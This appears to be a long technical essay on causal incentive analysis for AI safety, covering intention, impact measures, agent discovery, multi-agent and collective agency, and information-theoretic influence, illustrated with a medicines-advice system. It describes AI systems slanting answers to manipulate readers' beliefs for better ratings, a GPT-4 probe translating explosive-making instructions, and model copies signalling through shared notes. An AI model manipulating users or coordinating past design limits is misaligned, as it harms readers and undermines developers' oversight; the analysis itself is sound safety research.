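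Once the fact-checker is added, the system still has an instrumental control incentive on belief but no longer intends to influence it. The system now gives plain answers and scores 0.5. Suppose it switched to slanted answers while beliefs were guaranteed to stay as plain answers would leave them. It would score 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is worse, so it gives plain answers to avoid the deduction and not for their effect on belief.

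Ward and colleagues mainly criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition for requiring a particular intended outcome to be the best one possible under the policy. Their test case is a recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive videos. The user watches anything that is addictive or suits her taste, and sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest score. The system can't influence whether she falls asleep, yet under the 2018 definition it intends her to watch only when she does, and not when its choice of video makes her watch. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision affects. This definition still doesn't separate good recommenders from bad ones. Showing each user what she likes and showing everyone addictive videos are both optimal while users stay awake, and under either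 policy the system intends them to watch.

The role of belief is clearest in an old philosophical example, which Ward and colleagues also use. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

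In his thesis, published a few months later, Carey calls this kind of intention additive, because its test gives the rejected policy the chosen policy's effects. He adds a subtractive kind, which is present if the chosen policy does no better than the rejected one once those effects are taken away from it. In the original rating example, without the fact-checker, the slanted answer with the plain answer's beliefs scores 0.5, the same as the plain answer, so the system has both kinds of intention. Subtractive intention is closer to an instrumental control incentive, which also starts from the optimal policy but requires only that the expected score change.

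All three concepts have the same graphical criterion, a path D → X → U, but for intention the graph has to represent the agent's beliefs. If the medicines system wrongly believed that its answers could change the key, it could intend to change the key even though the developers' diagram has no such path. Its attempts would fail, but they might make some of its answers strange.

### Testing for intention from behaviour

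It is hard to read a causal model out of a neural network, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. An outcome that the system's policy would have produced counts as part of the system's reason for acting if the system changes its policy when that outcome is fixed. The requirement of minimality still applies. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the belief-based one if the system finds an optimal policy after every possible intervention and prefers one policy to another only when the first scores strictly higher.

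Ward and colleagues first applied their behavioural test of intention to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and collects a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places went for the coin and stopped heading for the end. Ward and colleagues say they could not feasibly check every minimal set of outcomes, so their result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

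They then tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by adding a sentence to a prompt and comparing the replies:

- A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that it had intended him to get medical help.
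- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple.
- In a version where the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 wrote out reasoning that named "monkey" as the first step. Once the user had said it, GPT-4 moved on to "banana".

The apple prompt is a useful control because it suggests that GPT-4 was not simply reacting to any mention of fruit. However, the demonstrations date from early 2024 and cover one model, and the paper shows a single exchange for each condition. Language models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so a few changed replies can't establish how often the pattern holds. Ward and colleagues counted a reply as a change of policy if its meaning was different, and they acknowledge that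 small changes in wording can also affect the output. In addition, telling a model that an ambulance is coming fixes the outcome for the test only if the model treats the sentence as true.

Their last example shows how the method can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, since it refused once he said he already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis and the pedestrian. Or it may have recognised them from the start, but given more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful once the user mentioned C-4 explicitly.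 In that case, they concede, it may have intended to teach him.

Developers would face the same difficulty with the medicines system. They could tell it that the reader has already submitted a good rating and see whether it stops slanting its answers. If it stopped, it might have been slanting them to get the rating, or the mention of ratings might have made it more careful.

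## Effects the agent has no reason to seek

When its answers are scored against a key, the medicines system gains nothing by changing what the reader believes or takes. It may still change both, because it has to answer and she may act on what she reads.

Carey describes the same problem in recommenders. The most persuasive videos may also be the ones a user would have clicked on anyway. If so, a recommender that picks them for the clicks will change her views, even if it gains nothing from the change. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a gaming system that chooses a new player's first opponent to make money. The player loses, becomes convinced that an expensive item is the key to success, and buys it. The designers could stop rewarding that change of mind, but the system would still have to pick an opponent, and losing could still have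 the same effect on the player. A commenter on the post noted that in the recommender's diagram, the arrow from posts to opinions remains after the designers remove the incentive.

### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis introduces the impact incentive to cover side effects as well as effects that help the agent. Roughly, a variable X has one if the agent can't get the best possible score without moving X away from where some other policy would have left it. The modeller has to choose that other policy (the baseline, π′), a distance function δ that measures differences in X, and a threshold c. An impact incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π, there is some setting ε of the random terms at which

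$\delta\big(X_{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, X_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c$

Here $X_{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ is the value X takes when the agent follows π. The thesis also takes an expectation of the distance, which is unnecessary because fixing ε fixes the distance.

The printed definition contains what must be a slip. It allows X to be only a variable that is *not* a descendant of the decision. By the descendant rule, no policy can change such a variable, so impact incentives could never exist. Carey's theorem requires the opposite, and his proof constructs an impact incentive on a descendant. The theorem is the one to follow. It states that a graph admits an impact incentive on X exactly when X and some utility node U are both descendants of the decision D:

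D → … → X and D → … → U

For an instrumental control incentive, X has to lie on the way to the score. Here the two paths can separate at D.

To prove soundness, first suppose D has no path to X. Then X takes the same value under every policy, and the distance is always 0. Now suppose D has no path to any utility node. Then every policy gets the same score, so all are optimal, including the baseline. The baseline is at distance 0 from itself, so it is an optimal policy with no impact.

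The proof of completeness uses the copying model from the earlier proofs, but with one path from D to X and another from D to U. The only optimal policy chooses 1, which makes X equal to 1. A baseline that always chooses 0 leaves X at 0, so the distance between the two outcomes for X is positive, and any smaller threshold works.

The second half of the soundness proof shows that the absence of an impact incentive can provide little assurance of safety. If nothing the system does affects its score, there is no impact incentive on anything, but only because every policy, including the harmful ones, is optimal.

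### The same list under every scoring rule

In the medicines example, the score is downstream of the answer whichever rule the developers use, so the graph admits an impact incentive on the reader's belief (B), what she takes (C) and how she feels in the morning (W). It admits none on the question or the key.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system is scored by key and can answer "safe", answer "unsafe" or leave the answer blank. For one common question, the key's answer is "safe" with probability 0.8. As before, the system's answer sways only 60% of readers. If it leaves the answer blank, these readers stay wary and believe the drugs are unsafe.

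The baseline is a blank answer, and δ is 1 if a reader's belief differs from what it would have been after a blank, and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy answers "safe" and scores 0.8. It changes the beliefs of 60% of readers, so there is an impact incentive on belief for any threshold below 1. But the system would still have scored 0.8 if those readers had kept their old beliefs, so it has no instrumental control incentive on belief.

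The graphical criterion adds little to the descendant rule. Developers can't train a system on a score that its output doesn't affect, so in practice a utility node is nearly always downstream of the decision, and the criterion then just lists the decision's descendants. The definition is more useful because it gives developers something to measure in a particular model, but the average distance (0.6 in this example) would often be a better guide than the distance at a single setting, since one unusual reader is enough to satisfy the formula.

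As with instrumental control incentives, a single harmless optimal policy is enough to remove an impact incentive. Suppose the system writes free text and the developers compare only its verdict with the key. It could then write "safe" so unconvincingly that nobody believes it, and still score 0.8. Every reader would believe the same thing as after a blank answer, so the model no longer has an impact incentive on belief. But the convincing answer also scores 0.8, and training on this score gives no reason to expect one wording over the other.

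### Whether side effects do harm

Effects that a system doesn't aim at may usually be mild. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world stable if such unmotivated effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Removing a system's incentive to influence something makes the system safe only if that thing is stable. They suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions.

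A reader's decision about her medicines looks much less stable. If the key has an outdated entry that wrongly reads "safe", the system will learn to repeat it, and readers who trust the answer may become ill, even though nothing in the scoring rewards their illness. Farquhar and colleagues note that a single natural behaviour with a bad outcome is enough to show instability, whereas proving stability is an open problem.

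Side effects can also be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues cite 2021 work by Armstrong and Gorman on variables that share information with the score. A system may influence these variables systematically without any incentive to do so. In the medicines example, the chemistry of the two drugs affects both the entry in the key and how the reader feels after taking the drugs, so an answer that matches a good key will tend to keep her well. All the good the system does for her under this rule is a side effect, so developers can't sensibly aim to eliminate side effects.

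The same kind of link can work against her. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose a drug company writes the answer key to increase sales. The system gains only by matching the key, and the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on which drugs readers take. Its answers will still be much the same as those of a system trained to sell drugs.

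### Penalising distance from a baseline

One remedy is to make side effects count against the score. An impact measure is a penalty for moving a chosen variable X away from a baseline value x′, so that the system maximises

$U - \lambda\,\delta(X, x')$

where λ > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. (Carey writes a plus sign, which makes the term a penalty only if λ is negative.) He observes that this objective gives the smallest impact possible for a given expected U. If another policy had the same expected U and a smaller expected distance, it would have a higher total, and the first policy wouldn't be optimal. The guarantee covers only the average distance, so the effect on some readers could still be large.

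In the medicines example, let the penalty apply to changes in belief relative to a blank answer. The expected scores under scoring by key are then:

| Answer | Mark from the key | Beliefs changed | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", convincing | 0.8 | 60% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| "Unsafe" | 0.2 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Blank | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| "Safe", unconvincing | 0.8 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

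If the unconvincing answer isn't available, the system still answers "safe" under a light penalty. Under a heavy penalty it answers "unsafe", which disagrees with the key four times out of five but leaves every reader believing what she would have believed anyway. If the system can write free text, its best answer under either penalty is the correct verdict, worded so that nobody will believe it.

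Before the developers added the penalty, the system had no reason to care about belief. Carey illustrates the change with a twin graph, which shows the actual world beside the one the baseline policy would have produced. For the medicines system, the second world contains a blank answer and the belief B′ that the same reader would have had after it. The penalty P is a new utility node with arrows from B and B′, which creates the path

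A → B → P

The graph now admits an instrumental control incentive on belief, the variable that the penalty was meant to protect. The system has this incentive when λ = 0.5 and only the first three answers are available. It then answers "safe" and scores 0.5, but it would score 0.8 if each reader instead had the belief she would have had after a blank.

The system has an incentive to keep belief close to the baseline, as the developers asked. If it succeeds completely, the answer doesn't affect C or W either, because {B} is a cut set between the answer and both of them. But this incentive makes the system a poor source of advice, because readers ask about their medicines to learn something.

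Carey argues that an impact measure makes more sense when designers know how a variable should behave and want to prevent drift from any cause. For example, they may worry that politically motivated creators are drawing users towards extremism, and want the recommender to suppress that content. If they worry that the recommender itself will manipulate users, he prefers a path-specific objective, which ignores the effects a decision has through a chosen variable. Users can then still discover new interests and change their minds. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar distinction between a system that doesn't intend to affect something and one that tries to keep it constant.

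### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline determines whether a penalty for changing a reader's belief also gives the system a reason to counteract other influences on her. If the baseline is the belief she arrived with, the penalty covers every change, including those other people cause, so the system would have a reason to talk her out of her pharmacist's advice. If the baseline is the belief she would have had after a blank answer, it already includes the pharmacist's influence, and the penalty covers only the difference the system's answer makes.

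In a longer conversation, the second baseline has a flaw: the system could answer "safe", collect the mark, and then use its next message to argue the reader back into her old belief. Designers can avoid this by comparing each message with silence at that point in the conversation, instead of silence from the start. The system then gains nothing by undoing its earlier effects, even those it should undo, such as the effects of a mistake it discovers later.

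Any "would have had" baseline also requires the developers to know what this particular reader would have believed in different circumstances. Carey suggests comparing probability distributions instead, which experiments can measure. The developers would give blank answers to one random group and real answers to another, and penalise the difference between the two groups' distributions of belief. This can miss large effects, as in the earlier example where half of all readers believe the answer and the other half believe the opposite.

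Supporters of impact measures don't necessarily expect them to work alone. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, another Alignment Forum post, suggests, among other uses, that a penalty could act as a regulariser, discouraging extreme solutions in case the designers got the main objective wrong. That is a reasonable use, provided the designers remember that the penalty is also part of what the system maximises.

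### Four cases

Everitt and colleagues ask separately whether a variable is useful to control and whether the agent can control it. The answers can differ, so there are four cases for the medicines system. "Reach" here means the set of variables that the system's output can affect.

| Case | Can the answer affect it? | Could the system gain by controlling it? | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
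| No reach | No | No | The key K, under scoring by rating | No answer changes the key, and the system would gain nothing if one did |
| Reach without incentive | Yes | No | Belief B, what she takes C and how she feels W, under scoring by key | Side effects are possible, and the graph admits an impact incentive |
| Reach with incentive | Yes | Yes | Belief B, under scoring by rating | The graph admits both an impact incentive and an instrumental control incentive |
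| Value of control without reach | No | Yes | The key K, under scoring by key | The key is safe only if the diagram has no missing arrow from the answer to the key |

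## Deciding which choices belong to the agent

All four cases treat the answer as the agent's decision and the developers' score as its goal. The person drawing the diagram chooses both, and a different choice can remove an incentive from the graph without changing the system.

### One system, two diagrams

Carey gives an example that he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A program uses Q-learning, which means that it learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. It sees a state X and takes an action D, which leads to a next state X′ and a reward R. The natural diagram treats the whole program as one agent that maximises reward:

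D → X′ → R

The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state because that state is on the path from the decision to the score. That seems right, since a system that learns from rewards can often get more reward by influencing its future surroundings.

Inside the program, however, is a function that only picks the action with the largest estimate, $q(x, d) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, d]$. A modeller could call that function the agent. Its score is then the estimate R̂, which depends directly on the state and the action:

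X → R̂ ← D

The action still changes the next state, but no path to R̂ goes through that state, so the instrumental control incentive has disappeared. The effect on the next state now looks like a side effect. Carey points out that the physical system is the same in both diagrams, so a harmful influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the objective.

Developers of the medicines system could make this mistake without noticing. Suppose they fit a predictor to past ratings, and the system picks the answer with the highest predicted rating, Ŝ. With the earlier figures, an accurate predictor gives plain answers a 0.5 probability of a good rating and slanted ones 0.6, so the system gives the slanted answer. A diagram with the real rating as the score has the path A → B → S and admits an incentive on the reader's belief. Replacing the real rating with the predicted one leaves only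 A → Ŝ, which admits no such incentive, even though the slanted answer's extra 0.1 still comes from its effect on readers' beliefs.

Drawing the estimator as a second agent, rewarded for accuracy, doesn't bring the incentive back. Actor-critic systems, which have two such parts by design, show why. The actor picks an action, and the critic predicts the reward for every possible action. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the actor the score Y, which is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's score is −(R − Y)², which is highest when Y matches the reward R. The action affects Y directly, and the critic's prediction affects its own score through Y. Neither path includes the next state or the reward, so under the single-agent criterion, neither part has an incentive to control them. Yet the two together learn to control the state to get reward.

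Christiano raised this case in private correspondence in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis, using a diagram in which the actor was not an agent. Kenton and colleagues reply that the correct diagram has two agents, so a single-agent criterion should not be applied to it. Their reply removes the wrong answer but doesn't provide the right one, and they acknowledge that an incentive concept for several agents still needs to be developed. They also note that a coarser diagram, which merges the actor and critic into one reward-maximising agent, is accurate too and does show the incentive.

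### Looking for what adapts

To choose between such diagrams, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

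The test gives every variable V a second node, its mechanism Ṽ, which determines how V depends on its parents. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy, and any other variable's mechanism is its probabilities given its parents. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that the second changes in response to the first. The agent has a chance to learn about a change to a mechanism and adapt, because the change affects every occasion, whereas a direct change to a variable affects a single occasion, after the agent has settled on its policy.

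In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise (its location, L). The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't (U). Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so it goes right. An experimenter who doesn't know which variable is the decision could proceed as follows:

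1. Move the cheese, so that it is on the left 90% of the time. Once the mouse has learned this, it goes left. This gives an arrow Ũ → D̃.
2. Put the cheese back and make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. It now has to aim left to end up on the right, and it does. This gives an arrow L̃ → D̃.
3. Hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, and change the ice again. The mouse no longer responds, so it cared about its location only as a means to the cheese.
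4. Restore the link between location and cheese, but put the mouse in a square regardless of its choice, and move the cheese again. The mouse doesn't respond to this either, so its earlier response was for the sake of what its choice would bring about.

Kenton and colleagues call the arrow Ũ → D̃ terminal because it passes both of their tests. It remains when nothing depends on U, which was already the case, and disappears when nothing depends on D. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the result is D → L → U, with D as the decision and U as the utility.

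### What the test implies for trained systems

Many trained systems fail this test on their own. An existing thermostat won't adapt if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, though the thermostat together with its design process is. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy doesn't adapt. A developer can truthfully say that a finished medicines model isn't an agent in this sense, but that offers little reassurance if the training that shaped its answers would have adapted them to readers' weaknesses.

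The predicted ratings are a less obvious case for the test. Suppose readers become suspicious of slanted answers and give them a good rating only 40% of the time. If the developers fit the predictor to new ratings, its estimate for slanted answers falls to 0.4 and the system switches to plain ones, so the policy has adapted to a change in how answers affect readers. If the developers never update the predictor, the system keeps slanting its answers, and only the original fitting process passes the test.

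Kenton and colleagues found the same problem in earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, who had proposed scoring a recommender by the clicks that a model of the user predicts. (Everitt is an author of both papers.) No path in that diagram runs from the posts through the user's influenced opinions to the score. But if the developers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how posts affect opinions will change the predictions, and so the policy. Only a diagram with arrows between mechanisms shows this. Everitt and colleagues probably had a different way of predicting clicks in mind, but the ordinary diagram is the same for both. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria are reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision's policy responds to another mechanism. This is a serious restriction, since developers commonly fit a score to data about the people the system affects.

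### Assumptions, and the choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
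- Only a decision's mechanism can have a terminal arrow entering it.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way.

Developers can't satisfy the last assumption for the medicines system. They would have to change how readers form beliefs, retrain the system and watch what happened, then repeat this for every other variable. Kenton and colleagues suggest using the procedure in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run, or as a thought experiment. The thought experiment is still useful, because asking whether the policy would change if readers reacted differently is enough to expose the problem with predicted ratings.

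They treat the first assumption as the most restrictive. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the procedure counts them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own score only because another agent adapts to its policy. The procedure classifies that choice as an ordinary variable, since the assumptions rule out agents that exploit such routes. A medicines system might have a route like this if a slanted style of answer gradually persuaded reviewers to mark more leniently.

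Even when all five assumptions hold, the verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the diagram, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility. If the modeller omits the score from the medicines diagram under scoring by rating, the procedure will likewise label the reader's belief as the system's goal. Carey also says that the approach still depends on which variables the modeller regards as mechanisms, and that this needs further research.

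### Several decisions by one agent

A conversation contains many answers, and a modeller can fit it into a theory with one decision in two simple ways. She can treat the whole policy as a single choice, which works for one agent, but Everitt and colleagues note in their Alignment Forum post that she then can't say which decision an incentive belongs to. Or she can study one decision at a time while holding the policies for the others fixed, but the result may then depend on the policies she chooses for the others.

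Carey illustrates this dependence with a combination lock that opens on 9-9. An agent picks the first digit, then the second, and scores 1 if the lock opens. If it picks 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, because only another 9 will open the lock. It has no such incentive after picking 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever it picks next.

He therefore distinguishes four versions of any incentive at a given decision. The incentive may exist under every policy for the other decisions, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy. Each version implies the next. In the lock example, the incentive exists under every optimal policy but not under every policy.

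Ruling out the weakest version of the instrumental control incentive, which requires only some policy of any kind, rules out all four. Carey shows that this is the same as replacing the other decisions with ordinary nodes and applying the single-decision criterion. If no path from the decision to a utility node passes through X after the replacement, none of the four versions exists on X. The path test therefore remains safe to use on a long conversation, provided the diagram includes all the turns and a single agent takes them.

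### Several agents

Holding the other agents' policies fixed can be misleading, because those agents adapt. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an adversary who becomes more cautious because they know you have more information. The extra information may then lower your score, which could never happen to a single agent that is free to ignore it.

Causal games extend the diagrams to this case by giving each agent its own decisions and utilities. Lewis Hammond and colleagues define them in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) and distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. If the fact-checker from the earlier example, who deducted 0.2 for every slanted answer, leaves after training, the system keeps giving plain answers because its policy is already in place, but if she leaves before training, it learns to give slanted ones.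 Hammond and colleagues represent the early departure as a change to a mechanism and the late one as a change to an ordinary variable, so the same graph can be used to work out the effects of either. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to cases where each agent knows about only some of the interventions. For instance, the developers might retrain the system after the fact-checker leaves, while readers still believe that someone is checking.

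These models describe behaviour well, but they make incentives harder to define. The definitions in the previous sections refer to every optimal policy, whereas in a game the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria. For example, suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. In the three equilibria, they both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each choose at random with particular odds. An incentive may exist in one equilibrium of a game and be absent in another.

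### Saved memory and copies

A system that answers each question separately can become a system with one long decision if its answers can influence each other. Suppose the medicines system saves a note M after answering one reader and reads it before answering the next:

A₁ → M → A₂ → B₂ → C₂ → W₂

If the two readers never meet, the first answer can affect what the second reader believes, what she takes and how she feels only through the note. Controls on the first reader, such as a pharmacy that hands over only one of that reader's drugs, don't block this path. A similar path may exist even if the system has no memory, because a reader can paste yesterday's answer into today's question.

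Whether the graph admits an incentive to use the note, M, depends on how the developers assign credit. If they credit the first answer only with its own mark, S₁, no path runs from M to that mark. If they credit it with S₁ + S₂, the note is on the path A₁ → M → A₂ → S₂. An answer can't change the question it responds to, but if the same reader comes back, the first answer can affect what she asks next. If the developers also add the marks together, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on her second question. Experiments are needed to determine whether training keeps the marks separate.

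Memory also weakens the claim that a finished model isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the reward. Its second choice depends on the result of the first. If a modeller leaves the first round out of the diagram, the remaining policy responds to how rewarding the options are, so the choice counts as a decision by their test. A medicines model with fixed weights could do the same if it kept notes on past ratings, and it might come to favour whatever readers rate highly without any retraining.

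If many copies of the system read one another's outputs, every answer may be an observation for some other copy. Holding the other copies' policies fixed is a poor approximation here, because the copies share their weights and a training step changes them all. It makes more sense to treat the shared policy as one choice, whose descendants include everything that any copy can affect.

This also undermines the two-item menu. A single answer of "safe" or "unsafe" carries very little information, but ten in a row have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and another copy could respond differently to each one. If that copy can write free text or run code, the routes that the menu seemed to close are still open.

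### When a group counts as one agent

Treating many copies as one agent is so far only a modelling choice. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for when it is justified. Under this test, a group is a collective agent if modelling it as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts its behaviour, including after interventions.

Their test compares a detailed model of the parts with a simpler model of the whole. One function, τ, translates the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones, and another, ω, translates the interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

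$\mathbb{P}_{\text{detailed};\,y}(\tau(V)) = \mathbb{P}_{\text{simple};\,\omega(y)}(V^*)$

Here V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. If there are several equilibria, both sides are sets of distributions, and the sets must match.

Actor-critic systems pass this test in the one-step case. Suppose the next state is 0 or 1, action a leads to state 1 with probability $s_a$, and the two states bring a reward with probabilities $r_0$ and $r_1$. The critic's best prediction for action a is

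$(1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1$

This is also the expected reward, so an actor that picks the action with the highest prediction picks the same action as a single agent that maximises reward, whatever the values of s and r. Jørgensen and colleagues justify the coarser diagram, which Kenton and colleagues had suggested without proving it valid. The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. With a half-trained critic, the match would be only approximate.

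Sharing a goal isn't enough to make two systems one agent. In the paper's counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same score, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they differ. They might be two copies choosing a format for their shared notes, where the new format is better but mixing formats is useless. If both use the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would always pick the new format. The abstraction fails because the simple model has only one solution, while the detailed model has two. It succeeds if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would count the pair as one agent in either case, so the two methods differ on whether a shared goal is enough to make two systems one agent.

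Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a first result for ruling out collective agency. It sets aside trivial agents, since any behaviour maximises their constant score. A group is at most a trivial agent if the policies of its parts don't respond to any other mechanism and the simple model loses no information about what the combined decision depends on. The result gives no assurance about a group with a memory that the modeller has overlooked. Even if the copies' weights are fixed, a description that leaves out their shared notes loses information, so the second condition fails.

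Their only experiment is a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries who vote on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model of each country as a single agent could predict the outcome. The baseline predicted no change.

| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, and payments make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
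| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first rule had to do well because it maximises a sum of the citizens' utilities that has the same form as the country's assumed utility. The median vote result is more informative because a country would not necessarily behave like one agent under that rule. Under the third rule, the outcome depends on who happens to be picked, so a model that predicts one fixed level for each country will often be far off.

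Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the test to groups of language models that share a memory, exchange messages or act on the same environment. They also mention that debate, a safety method in which models argue against each other, could fail if the debaters began to act as one agent. They present these ideas as starting points for future research and report no experiments on language models.

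## Measuring how much influence gets through

A causal influence diagram can't show how strong an effect or an incentive is. Carey writes that this would take detailed knowledge of how strongly the variables affect one another. In their Alignment Forum post, Everitt and colleagues leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work. Information theory and probability already offer ways to measure reach, but the strength of an incentive is harder to measure.

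To illustrate, take a question about two drugs that often make people ill when combined, and add invented numbers to the chain A → B → C → W:

| Link | Event | Probability in one case | Probability in the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to belief | She believes the drugs are safe | 80% after "safe" | 20% after "unsafe" | 0.6 |
| Belief to action | She takes both drugs | 50% if she believes they are safe | 20% if she doesn't | 0.3 |
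| Action to outcome | She is unwell in the morning | 60% if she takes both | 10% if she leaves one in the box | 0.5 |

The first row matches the earlier example, in which the answer sways 60% of readers. From the table, we can calculate that 44% of readers take both drugs after reading "safe", and 32% are unwell the next morning. After reading "unsafe", 26% take both and 23% are unwell.

### Information along the chain

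Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$

The unit is the bit, which is the information in a yes or no when both are equally likely. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, start from a standard result called the data-processing inequality. In a chain U → X → Y, Y can't carry more information about U than X does. What the reader takes, for example, reveals no more about the answer she saw than her belief would. Applying the inequality repeatedly to the medicines chain gives

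$I(A;W) \leq \min\{\,I(A;B),\; I(B;C),\; I(C;W)\,\}$

The weakest link therefore limits the whole chain. The size of the output also limits influence, because an answer chosen from n options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. The maximum is 1 bit for the two-item menu and 6,000 bits for a 1,000-character text using 64 symbols.

Suppose the developers fix the question and toss a coin to choose between the answers "safe" and "unsafe". With the numbers in the table, the three links carry about 0.28, 0.07 and 0.20 bits, and the answer and the outcome share only 0.007 bits. The coin matters because mutual information also includes correlations that the answer doesn't cause. For example, people with serious illnesses may ask different questions and so get different answers, and they are also more likely to wake up unwell for other reasons.

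The chain loses more information than the inequality guarantees, since 0.007 is well below 0.07. Polyanskiy and Wu survey stronger versions, in which each noisy link multiplies the information by some factor below 1. For links like these, the factor is at most the difference in the last column of the table. The answer and the outcome can then share at most 0.28 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04 bits, which is still about six times the actual 0.007.

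Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) used the same quantity to measure an agent's control over its surroundings. Their measure, empowerment, is the largest mutual information the agent could create between its actions and what its sensors later register, over all the odds with which it could choose its actions. The medicines system has no sensor in the reader's bedroom, but one can put W in its place:

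$\max_{p(a)} I(A;W)$

With these numbers, the result is again about 0.007 bits. Taking the maximum matters when a system always answers "safe". Its answer never varies, so it shares no information with the outcome, but the system's empowerment is unchanged because it could have answered differently.

### Few bits and high stakes

Bits measure how many outcomes an agent can tell apart or choose between, regardless of how much those outcomes matter. Suppose a pharmacy's computer dispenses both drugs whenever the system answers "safe" and withholds one whenever it answers "unsafe". The patient takes whatever she is given, and the combination always makes her ill. The output is only one bit, but it completely determines W. The number of bits would be the same if the combination killed her instead of making her ill.

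Small fractions of a bit can also be dangerous when many people read an answer. Suppose one answer kills 1 reader in 1,000 and the other kills nobody. If a coin toss decides which answer is given, the answer carries about 0.0005 bits of information about whether a particular reader dies. If a million people read the fatal answer, about 1,000 of them die.

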